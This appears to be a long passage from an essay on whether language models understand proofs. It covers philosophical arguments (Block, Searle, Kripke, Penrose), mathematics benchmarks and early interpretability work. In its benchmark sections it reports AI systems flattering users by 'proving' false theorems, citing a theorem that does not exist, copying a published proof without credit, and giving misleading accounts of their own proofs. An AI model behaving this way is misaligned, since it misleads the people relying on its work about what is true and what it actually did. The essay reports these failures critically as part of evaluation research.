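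Performance can also make a system look better than it is. Yetman imagines Maha driving home along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or she may always turn right when she is lost, which in her town happens to lead to the school. Coming home without the children wouldn't show that she had no map, because roadworks might have blocked every route.

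Tests designed for people are especially hard to interpret when given to language models. Millière and Buckner (2024), in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss the stories psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did about as well on these as a nine-year-old. But language models did much worse after small changes to the stories, even though the stories still involved a false belief. We can interpret a child's good score because we have some idea of how children arrive at their answers, but we can't assume that a model arrives at them in the same way.

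We can blame a model's failure on performance rather than competence only if we can name the obstacle, and if the model succeeds once someone removes it without helping with the mathematics. If the model succeeds after we tell it the lemma's new name, the problem was probably performance. If it succeeds with √12 only after we tell it to count factors of 3, the problem was probably competence, because that hint is part of the mathematics.

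### Block's look-up table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains a famous argument that good behaviour is never enough. Its target is a version of Alan Turing's proposal that a machine is intelligent if people who converse with it by typing can't tell it from a person. Block makes the proposal as strong as he can. He drops the human judge, who might be easy to fool, and requires the capacity to respond sensibly to anything that anybody might type. The argument then goes like this:

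1. On a purely behavioural view, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. There are only finitely many words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite.
3. A large and clever team could in principle list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible.
4. A machine could use the list to converse. It would find the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, pick one at random, and print the next sentence.
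5. This machine would have the capacity to respond sensibly to anything.
6. But it would not be intelligent. All the intelligence it displayed would be that of the team that wrote the list.
7. So the purely behavioural view is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The argument works just as well against purely behavioural criteria for understanding a proof, because the list includes every conversation about √2 that fits into an hour, with a sensible reply to every what-if question an examiner could ask.

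Premise 6 is the most contestable. Block defends it with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Both grandmasters face brilliant chess, but none of the brilliance is Jones's. The look-up machine also just passes on thinking that other people did, in its case in advance. This comparison seems right, but it leaves open what the machine lacks. Block says only that it lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, and wishes he could say more.

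Delarivière and Van Kerkhove warned that it may be mere chauvinism to deny understanding to a fully competent system. Block answers this well by saying he would call Martians intelligent if they behaved as intelligently as we do but processed information quite differently. His argument rules out only one way of producing answers.

### The size of the table

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine, and Block's own rough estimate shows why. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Any real system that converses this well must work some other way.

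According to Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), several writers have concluded from this that, to explain how a compact, efficient program could pass the same test, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, a small program might understand a great deal even though the table, with exactly the same behaviour, understands nothing. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

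*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the idea into a formula. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂m / (mb) on the paper's measure of intelligence. With 100-bit entries, a table of 1,024 entries scores about 0.0001, and one of about a million entries scores about 0.0000002. The score falls as the table covers more questions, however good its answers are.

Block replies that the behavioural view is an account of what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. I think his second reply is better for anyone choosing criteria for understanding.

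Block set out to refute only the purely behavioural view of intelligence. Someone who says that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly and isn't impossibly large has given up that view, because the limit on size is a condition on what is inside the system.

A look-up table could easily pass a narrow test without being impractically large. Separate 600-character proofs that √n is irrational, for every non-square n up to a million, would take up about 0.6 gigabytes and fit on a phone. A wide test excludes tables but not other kinds of mimicry. The template that replaces 2 with n in the proof for √2 is only a few lines long, and it produces a text for every whole number, though many of the texts are wrong.

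Block gives another example, this time without an enormous table, in which a computer works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks it would only mimic your philosophising. This example is less convincing than the table, because the simulation would reproduce, step by step, whatever process in your brain does the understanding.

*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) argues that behavioural tests could detect Block's machine if they targeted the processes between input and output in enough detail. But tests that look only at typed answers can't detect a perfect table, since all its answers are sensible by definition. They can tell us more about imperfect systems, whose mistakes can reveal their method. If a model simplifies √12 correctly but gets √18, √45 and √50 wrong, it probably looks only for factors of 4. *Understanding AI*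 (2024) is more cautious. It argues that a humanlike table would have to be so large that it is only logically possible, but that behavioural methods can never completely rule out a mimic. In the first part of their introduction, Millière and Buckner treat Block's machine as the default hypothesis, and say that rejecting it requires a careful look at how a model learns and what happens inside it.

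### Whether meaning needs contact with the world

Block's argument allows language models to understand, provided that they don't work like his table. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that running any program isn't enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and identifies the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says that he has everything a computer could get from running the program, and he still understands none of the Chinese.

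Many people reply that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer assumes that nothing inside him could understand Chinese unless he did, which is what his critics deny. But he adds that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which.

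Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) concentrates on this missing connection. Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains each unfamiliar symbol with more unfamiliar symbols. Bender and Koller apply the idea to language models:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
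2. The training data of a language model contain only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn such a relation from the expressions alone.
4. So a model that trains only on text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict what one islander will reply to the other. It can take that islander's place in small talk. But when the other islander is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered sticks or bears. They gave a similar prompt to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears, so the argument now depends on premise 3 rather than on failures of this kind.

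There is some evidence against the premise that text carries information only about text. Yetman describes an experiment that gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. When they instead rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between colours, the model scored 36%. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another, and the examples were enough to connect those relations to the codes. The scores are modest, but they are hard to explain if the premise is true.

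The argument from contact with the world is even weaker in mathematics. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that people don't get the concept of a prime number directly from perception either. They describe a view on which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text is full of such relations. The √2 proof fits this view well. It uses only two facts about √2, that it is positive and that its square is 2, and "even", "divides" and "lowest terms" all describe relations among whole numbers. A model that had mastered these relations would have everything the proof needs.

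Searle would also have a better chance of learning what the symbols meant if they were arithmetic instead of Chinese. After enough practice, he might notice that adding one symbol never changes anything, that multiplying by another never does, and that the rest follow in a fixed order. From this he could work out that the symbols stood for numbers. No amount of practice with the Chinese symbols would show him in this way that one of them meant "hamburger".

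Bender and Koller intend their argument to cover some abstract subjects. One of their examples is a model that trains on Java programs without seeing what the programs do. But premise 2 isn't true of a model that trains against Lean, because the model receives a verdict after each attempt on whether the proof works. Although that verdict has nothing to do with physical things such as bears, it does concern what follows from what, the relation that matters most in a proof.

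The argument still has some force when mathematics is applied to the world. A model might handle the √2 proof well but be unable to tell whether a drawer contains an even number of socks. That would be a limitation, but hardly a failure to understand the proof.

### Which rule a model follows

Even if a model's words have meanings, they may not have the same meanings as ours. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, adapt an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke developed from Wittgenstein. Kripke defined a function called "quus", which agrees with "plus" until the numbers get larger than any that people have used so far, and then gives different results. Nobody's past sums show whether they were using plus or quus. Tanswell and Berg argue as follows:

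1. A language model learns from finitely many examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, which disagree about other cases.
3. So a perfect record, however long, doesn't show that the model will continue as mathematicians would.
4. With people, we have good reason to expect agreement. They share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way. Language models are more like an alien intelligence.
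5. So a model's record can make it very probable that its next proof is correct, but this is not the kind of justification that mathematicians expect from a proof.

The deviation could come anywhere. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 = 4 except on line 1389 of a proof, where 2 + 2 = 5. They don't claim the model would be following this rule or any other. A random number generator might print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 without following the rule "add 2".

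This argument is about trust, so it doesn't show that language models can only mimic. Tanswell and Berg argue for that claim separately, drawing on Hamami and Morris's account of plans. They say that when a language model writes "we need to show", the phrase doesn't report any planned activity, so the model is only imitating mathematics. They are sympathetic to this argument but worry that it unfairly changes the standard so that no AI could ever count as doing mathematics. The argument also assumes that no planning went into the proof, which is hard to assume about current models.

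The first three premises of the rule-following argument apply equally to people, since we also learned to add from finitely many sums. Only premise 4, which is an empirical claim, distinguishes the models from us. Tanswell and Berg support it partly by pointing out that language models already respond in strange and arbitrary ways. But they also say that their argument would apply to models however reliable they became, and it is difficult to maintain both. If models stopped making strange mistakes, much of the support for premise 4 would disappear. Models would still not share our biology or upbringing, which is a reason for caution but not for thinking that no evidence could ever be enough.

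Researchers can also look beyond a model's record to its internal processes. To answer 5 on line 1389, a model would need some process that distinguishes that line from the others and changes the result of the addition, and researchers can look for it. A follower of Kripke might object that any finite mechanism, like any finite record, is compatible with many rules. That is a serious objection if we want to know what the model means by "plus", but Tanswell and Berg want to predict what it will do next, and knowing how a mechanism works is a good way to do that.

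Lean removes part of the problem, since it would reject 2 + 2 = 5 on any line. Tanswell and Berg reply that a language model might mistranslate an informal proof into Lean, and Lean would then check something other than the original proof. They are right, but a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original, and doesn't have to worry about strange rules in the steps.

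### Whether understanding needs conscious grasp

Some people would say that understanding a proof means consciously seeing why the theorem is true. On this view, a model could use every word correctly and follow all the right rules, and still lack that experience. They would add that language models aren't conscious, so they can only mimic understanding.

The idea that understanding involves an experience has some merit. Avigad mentions the warm feeling of insight that even experts get from the proof with Gaussian integers. But people can have the feeling without understanding, as when a hasty reader feels that the template's invalid proof about √12 makes perfect sense. A mathematician also still understands the √2 proof while she is asleep and not having the feeling. A defender of the view could say that she understands it because she could have the experience if she woke up and thought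 about the proof. But then someone who could explain, adapt and repair the proof, but never had any such experience, wouldn't understand it at all, which is hard to believe.

The claim that language models aren't conscious is also hard to establish. Van Duijn and colleagues report that there is no agreed measure of consciousness in these models, and that researchers generally regard models' reports about their own experience as weak evidence. Anyone unsure whether models are conscious should be equally unsure whether this argument works.

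The physicist Roger Penrose defended a related view, but instead of appealing to experience, he argued that there is something computers can't do. Following the philosopher John Lucas, he started from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Penrose held that a computer working by fixed formal rules therefore can't see that its rules are consistent, but that human mathematicians can. Aaronson summarises the standard replies. A computer doesn't have to work within a system that we know to be sound, any more than people do. Mathematicians, including Gottlob Frege, have also been wrong about consistency. And a programmer could make a computer print that it believes its rules are consistent, and answer questions about why. If Penrose objects that these answers wouldn't reflect true understanding,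 he is making a claim about what happens inside the computer rather than what it can do, and he needs evidence about that.

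## Tests of behaviour: changed problems, false theorems and new ones

A model that recites proofs and a model that can derive them should start to behave differently when they are given a changed version of a familiar problem, a false theorem, or a problem with no published solution. Researchers have built tests of all three kinds.

### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is usually a fixed set of problems with an answer key, so a model may have seen the problems during training, which researchers call contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms. In dataset contamination, the training data contain the test questions or near copies, so the model can answer from memory. In task contamination, the training data contain many other problems of the same type. A model that has seen three school word problems may need real reasoning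 to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only something like muscle memory to solve the next.

Writing new questions, such as one about √1372, prevents dataset contamination but not task contamination. Task contamination makes a good score harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, because people also come to understand mathematics through practice.

Memorising a question does not guarantee a right answer either. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to three small models from 2023. They counted a question as memorised if the model could reproduce its answer options word for word from the question alone. Accuracy was 47.2% lower on average on the memorised questions than on the others. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the same model does both rote learning and real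 learning. But the models may have seen these questions without the answers, and so memorised the options without learning which one was right.

### Changing the numbers

The simplest way to stop a model relying on memorised answers is to change the questions. GSM8K is a popular, fixed set of school word problems. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the fixed set with many controlled variants, as Nwadike and colleagues explain. A model that has memorised the answer to one problem can't reuse it when the numbers are different.

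A model that has only learned a template can still pass this test, because the same calculation works for every variant, just as a copied √2 proof can be adapted to √3, √5 and √7. A better test makes a small change that breaks the familiar method, as the change from 3 to 12 does, provided that the model hasn't memorised a solution to the changed problem. MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark, made both kinds of change to hard competition problems. Scores fell much more when the original method no longer worked, and models sometimes applied it anyway. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, long before AI systems were proving research-level theorems, so the test's design is now more useful than its scores.

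### Asking for a proof of a false theorem

Asking a model to prove a false statement also tests whether it depends on what makes a proof work. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) collected problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model turn each into a plausible but false statement. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reworded the results and threw out the bad ones. This left 501 problems, of which 318 ask for a proof and the rest come from problems with a definite answer.

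One of their examples concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. Let k be a positive whole number smaller than n. Suppose that whenever a real polynomial aₖxᵏ + … + a₁x + a₀ divides P, at least one of the numbers a₀, …, aₖ is 0. The original problem was to prove that P has a non-real root, and the altered problem is to prove that all its roots are real.

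The polynomial P = x² + 1, with k = 1, refutes the altered version. If a₁x + a₀ divides P, then a₁ must be 0, because otherwise P would have a real root. So P meets all the conditions, yet its roots are i and −i. Someone who starts writing a proof without first trying a simple case may not notice that the claim is false.

Petrov and colleagues call a response sycophantic if it offers a proof of the false statement. The best kind of response disproves the statement and recovers the original theorem. Another language model sorted the responses and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 240. The table shows results for four of the eleven models. Its last two columns cover only the problems that ask for a proof, split by whether the model could solve the original version.

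| Model | False statements it "proved" | Original problems it solved | "Proved" when it could solve the original | "Proved" when it could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 64.7% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 47.1% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 48.7% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

As expected, models accepted false statements more often when the original problem was too hard for them. It is more troubling that being able to prove a theorem did not reliably enable a model to reject a statement that contradicts it. GPT-5 had the lowest overall rate of the eleven models, but it still "proved" about a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it could prove (fourth column).

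The models may have known that the statements were false but gone along with the user. Petrov and colleagues found that even Qwen3-4B, a small model, could disprove the false statements in the vast majority of cases when they asked it to. They conclude that the user's mistaken belief influenced the answers. This would make the failures a matter of performance rather than competence. But asking for a disproof also tells the model that the statement is false, and working that out is much of the task. A fairer comparison would be to ask whether the statement is true, without hinting at the answer.

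A model that has memorised the original competition problem could also do well on this test by spotting the altered words and restoring the theorem, without reasoning about either version. The risk is greater for models trained after the 2025 problems and their solutions had spread online. A model could also learn to challenge every statement it is asked to prove, so a good test has to include true statements. The eleven models all date from 2025, so their rates shouldn't be taken as those of current systems.

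### Removing a hypothesis

A false theorem made by deleting one condition is closer to the what-if questions that philosophers discuss, because it concerns what that condition contributes. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) generated such problems automatically in Lean. They took a proved theorem of the form "for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)", deleted H₁, and asked the model for an x that satisfies H₂ but not C. The model first reasoned in ordinary prose to find such an x, then wrote a formal proof that it works, which Lean checked.

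The lemma from the √2 proof shows how this goes. In general form, it has two hypotheses:

- H₁: n is prime.
- H₂: n divides a².
- C: n divides a.

Without H₁, the task is to find n and a such that n divides a² but not a. Suppose the model proposes n = 12 and a = 6. It then has to prove in Lean that 12 divides 36 but not 6. Once Lean accepts both proofs, the model has shown that the lemma needs some condition on n.

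Li and colleagues also give the model partial credit for proving that its n is not prime, since any counterexample must violate the deleted hypothesis. Otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. This helps with training because the model learns something even from failed attempts, but a wrong answer can also get the credit. For example, a model can get it for n = 6, which is not prime but is not a counterexample either, because 6 divides a whenever it divides a².

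Some of the tasks have no solution. Lean first removes any hypothesis that the original proof doesn't use, but the theorem may not need all the hypotheses that remain. For example, the six-step proof assumes that a/b is in lowest terms. Even without that assumption, a² never equals 2b² for positive whole numbers, so a model that looks for a counterexample will never find one.

The method produced about 575,000 candidate problems. After training, the model found and proved counterexamples on its first attempt 47% to 74% more often, in relative terms, than the strongest other model Li and colleagues tried.

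A correct counterexample is good evidence that a hypothesis matters, but weak evidence that the model understands why. A program that tries small values of n and a in order will soon reach n = 4 and a = 2, and Lean has a tool that tests statements on random cases. This kind of search is less likely to work on harder problems. To refute the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, one has to think of something like the absolute value function, which has a corner at 0. Even then, the counterexample shows only that the new statement is false, and the model does not have to identify which step of the old proof no longer works.

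### Explaining a rule and breaking it

A person who can state a rule correctly can usually apply it, at least in easy cases. In 2025 Mancoridis and colleagues introduced the phrase "Potemkin understanding" for cases in which a language model explains a concept correctly but misapplies it in ways that no person who could give that explanation would. In one example, a model explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out most misunderstandings, but that models may misunderstand in other ways.

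Their concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology. Some of the failures may also have causes other than misunderstanding. A language model may fail with rhymes, for instance, because they depend on sound and it works with written tokens.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found something similar in proofs. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses logical languages simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The letters in its formulas have no specific meaning, so remembering theorems doesn't help a model. Its 15 tasks include writing proofs, checking them, and filling in missing parts. A program grades the answers.

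Many models wrote proofs containing an invalid step, then rejected the same step when given it on its own. A student would be doing the same if they wrote "12 divides a², so 12 divides a" in a proof and, when asked about that sentence the next day, immediately said it was false. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards and found a lot of this instability even in the strongest.

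A tired mathematician can also write a false line in a long proof and see the mistake at once when a colleague points to it. We would say she knew better and slipped. The same may be true of a model, especially since judging a single step is easier than keeping track of a whole argument. But people slip less often when they take care. If a model kept making the same error with plenty of time to check its work, calling the error a slip would be less convincing.

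ProofGrid also separates models that score similarly on ordinary tests. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 94% and 49%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that much of the success on ordinary tests comes from stored knowledge. The scores fit that explanation, but a low ProofGrid score could also come from a model that is good at mathematics and bad at following the exact rules of an unfamiliar notation.

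To reduce this problem, their checker ignores small slips in notation and finds the first serious error. Using it, they found that many models had a sound overall strategy but made mistakes in carrying it out, the reverse of a proof checker such as Lean, which gets every step right without having a plan. But because the formulas have no content, ProofGrid can't test whether a model understands a mathematical idea, such as the use of lowest terms in the √2 proof.

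### Asking for the plan

*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests planning more directly. In one task, a model writes an ordered plan for solving a problem, without carrying it out. A strong language model then compares the plan with a reference. In another task, the model sees the first 20%, 50% or 80% of a worked solution and has to choose the next step.

GPT-5.2 scored 85.1 out of 100 on whole plans and 41.0 on next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 and 49.4, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.2 and 34.2. Kuang and colleagues infer that models can plan in advance but struggle to adapt a plan as they go.

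The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A solution can often continue in several sensible ways, but the scoring gives credit only for continuations that resemble the reference. For example, after deriving a² = 2b², one could show that a is even or count factors of 2, and both approaches work even though only one would match the reference. Some of the scores for whole plans are also hard to believe. GLM-4.7 and a large reasoning model from Qwen scored below 9, while Llama 4 Scout, which is much weaker at mathematics, scored 36.2. The format of the answers may have affected these results more than the quality of the plans did.

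The plans also contain less than the ones Hamami and Morris have in mind. A model has to list subgoals and label the skill each one needs, such as calculation or applying a theorem. It does not have to explain why it chose those subgoals over others, so a memorised outline can get full marks.

Kuang and colleagues include a task that is harder to pass by reciting outlines. A model reads a solution that may contain a mistake, says whether it is correct, finds the first wrong step and suggests a repair. None of the commercial models reached 65% accuracy in judging whether solutions were correct, where guessing would be right about half the time if correct and incorrect solutions were equally common. The models could often explain why a step needed changing but did not use the explanation to produce a useful next step. A what-if question about √12 also requires finding and repairing a failed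 step, although there the step fails because the theorem has been changed.

### Research problems with unpublished solutions

All these tests use problems with published answers, or problems made from such answers. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the round held in spring 2026. It used ten problems from fields as different as computability theory and stochastic equations, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, allowing 24 hours and no human help. About 30 experts then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

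The organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and have them check and revise one another's work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each solved five, and Momus, from Princeton, solved one. Together, the four systems solved seven different problems. Technical faults kept ProofCouncil from returning anything on one problem and disrupted Momus's run.

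Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported this as a human victory, although no human took the test. The contributors each solved a problem in their own field, taking from a few hours to several months, and nobody expected one person to solve all ten in a day. The organisers had also picked problems that several other models had failed to solve in 30-minute attempts, which made the test harder than a random sample of such problems.

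The referees' comments are more useful than the scores for judging understanding. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper Möbius band, made by twisting a strip and joining its ends, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The new problem he contributed replaces paper, which doesn't stretch, with flat triangles that shrink along one edge and stretch along the other two. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed that proof line by line in places, even using the same labels T, B, D and H, and never cited it. The referees said a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this.

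This is bad scholarship, but adapting a proof to a related problem is one of the abilities on Avigad's list. Schwartz had designed the problem so that nobody could use his theorem as it stood. He wrote that a solver who relied on his paper would have to understand its proofs and translate them to a different kind of map. Momus applied the theorem directly, without that translation, although the theorem is about maps that preserve distances and the maps in the problem don't. This is the same sort of mistake as using the template for √2 on √12. The other three systems had to make the argument work under the new conditions, and the referees agreed that they had succeeded.

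Other faults suggest a weaker grasp:

- In a geometry problem from Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of his earlier papers for a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem.
- On a problem about matroids, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step with a vague appeal to standard arguments. The referees found this pattern in many of the solutions.
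- On a problem about random sums, ProofCouncil reduced the question to a criterion that is really a case of a well-known conjecture, but didn't recognise it. It therefore missed a published theorem that would have settled many more cases.
- In a correct solution to the computability problem, ProofCouncil included an outline of its strategy that one referee called "at best misleading". The technical steps did not depend on the outline.

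The last of these is the reverse of Potemkin understanding, since the proof is right and the explanation is wrong. Avigad and Hills both count the ability to explain an argument as part of understanding, so a good proof with a false summary is a mixed result on their accounts. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about lattices was also flawless, but a referee described it as the human argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Readers can check such a proof, but they then face the difficulty Poincaré described.

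Some of the work was impressive. ProofCouncil settled a question about a stochastic equation by a different method from the contributors' and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. When Sucharit Sarkar asked whether a certain space is always contractible (roughly, whether it can be shrunk to a point), all four systems found counterexamples. Sarkar and his co-authors had first spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the false answer. But the problem was phrased neutrally, so this success doesn't show that the systems would have resisted a request to prove that the space is always contractible.

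Results improved quickly. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems in October and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. But referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. This round deducted points for wrong answers, so a system could gain by recognising that a proof was bad and withholding it. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's system Siege declined five of the problems and solved three of the five it attempted, so it still submitted two inadequate proofs.

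### What a new problem rules out

A model can't recite a proof that nobody has published. This is the main advantage of First Proof over older benchmarks, and other researchers get part of it by using statements from very recent papers, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes. But the problem about triangles shows that a new problem can closely resemble something in the literature. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that a proof can be correct, pass a proof checker and still not be new. A system that looks for the nearest published argument and adapts it will do well on many new problems.

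Mathematicians do this all the time, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as mimicry. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes about two of the solutions that OpenAI released in October 2026. Both use a construction that Sauer had used in unexpected places, and he says the two problems could hardly be further apart. He calls the solutions deeply creative. One can't tell from the statement of a problem that a tool from a distant field will help, and the tool works only if its conditions hold in the new setting.

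However, a system might find such combinations either by seeing what the problem has in common with the tool or by trying hundreds of tools and keeping whatever passes checking. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, described a problem whose contributors had thought of a strategy but found it too tedious to pursue. An AI system carried it out. Trying hundreds of tools doesn't rule out understanding, since somebody has to recognise that an attempt has worked, but it lets a system succeed with much less insight than a person would need.

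How often a model answers a question correctly is better evidence of understanding than whether it ever does. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians describe 100 research-level questions with known answers. When five models had one attempt each, 41 questions remained unsolved. That number fell to 16 after three of the models had 20 more attempts each, and to 2 after further attempts by two models that think for longer. A question counted as solved if any attempt gave the right answer, so some of the improvement may come from lucky guesses.

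Collections of successes have a similar weakness. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. These results are very strong evidence of what the model can do, but weak evidence of when it fails. First Proof chooses its problems in advance and publishes the failures too, so its results can show when models fail, even though it has only ten problems.

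### Abilities that remain untested

The tests cover some of the abilities and what-if questions from the philosophical accounts much better than others:

| What a reader who understands can do | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a step is valid | ProofGrid | Steps that depend on mathematical ideas |
| Notice that a changed theorem is false | BrokenMath | Locating the step where the old proof fails |
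| Say what a hypothesis is for | *Learning to Disprove* | Its role in a particular proof |
| Give the plan of a proof | The planning tasks of Kuang and colleagues | The reasons for choosing that plan |
| Adapt a proof to a related problem | First Proof, on some problems | A range of related problems around one theorem |
| Explain why anyone would think of a step | None of these | Everything |
| Pick out the key idea | None of these | Everything |

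The last two rows are hard to test because they have no answer key. For a famous proof, a model can repeat what teachers have said about it. For a new proof, an expert has to judge the answer, and experts may disagree. The same problems arise in telling an explanation from a valid argument that runs in the wrong direction, as in the example of countable sets. Abouzaid and colleagues consider coming up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions at least as important as proving things, but they say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can do it.

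First Proof gives each system a single attempt with no further conversation, so referees can only read what it wrote. They could fairly easily add some of what is missing by questioning the system about its own proof, as a university examiner would question a student who might not understand her thesis. Referees who accepted ProofCouncil's solution about the stochastic equation, for example, could weaken one of the assumptions and ask which lemma fails first, whether another argument could replace it, and why the proof needed that lemma. No textbook would contain the answers, because the proof would be new, and the referees would already know the proof well enough to mark the answers.

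## Evidence from inside the network

An examiner who questions a system about its proof has only its answers to go on. Someone with a copy of the network can also study the calculation that produces those answers. A computer can record every intermediate number in the calculation, change one, and run the rest again. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can measure and change a brain, an economy or the weather so precisely.

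We can describe exactly how a network computes its output, because we have its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the arithmetic that combines them. But that description is like a formal proof with millions of steps, complete but too long for people to follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for simpler descriptions that are still true of the network.

### Features

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list through a series of layers. Some layers copy information from earlier tokens. Others process each token's list separately and, among other things, add stored facts to it. The model uses the final list to compute a score for every possible next token.

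A feature is a pattern in these activations that stands for some property of the input. According to the leading hypothesis, which Beckmann and Queloz explain at length, a feature is a direction. A list of 1,000 activations is a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. For example, the further the point lies in the direction for "even number", the more strongly the model represents that property. Such a space has room for far more than 1,000 directions nearly at right angles to one another, so a model can store more features than it has neurons. As a result, a single neuron usually contributes to many features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The method is still disputed because some entries may be statistical artefacts.

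In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. The researchers then set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This last test matters most because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes, whereas a pattern can accompany a property without having any such effect.

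Beckmann and Queloz's best example of a model that keeps track of a changing situation is Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which one move can flip many of the opponent's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to name legal moves, even after openings that the researchers had kept out of its training. Li's team then trained probes, small programs that read a property off the model's activations, and could use them to recover what was on each of the 64 squares. A later study found that the model stores the board more simply than Li's team had thought, as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When researchers changed the stored state of a square, the model named moves that were legal only on the altered board.

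### What-if questions about a network

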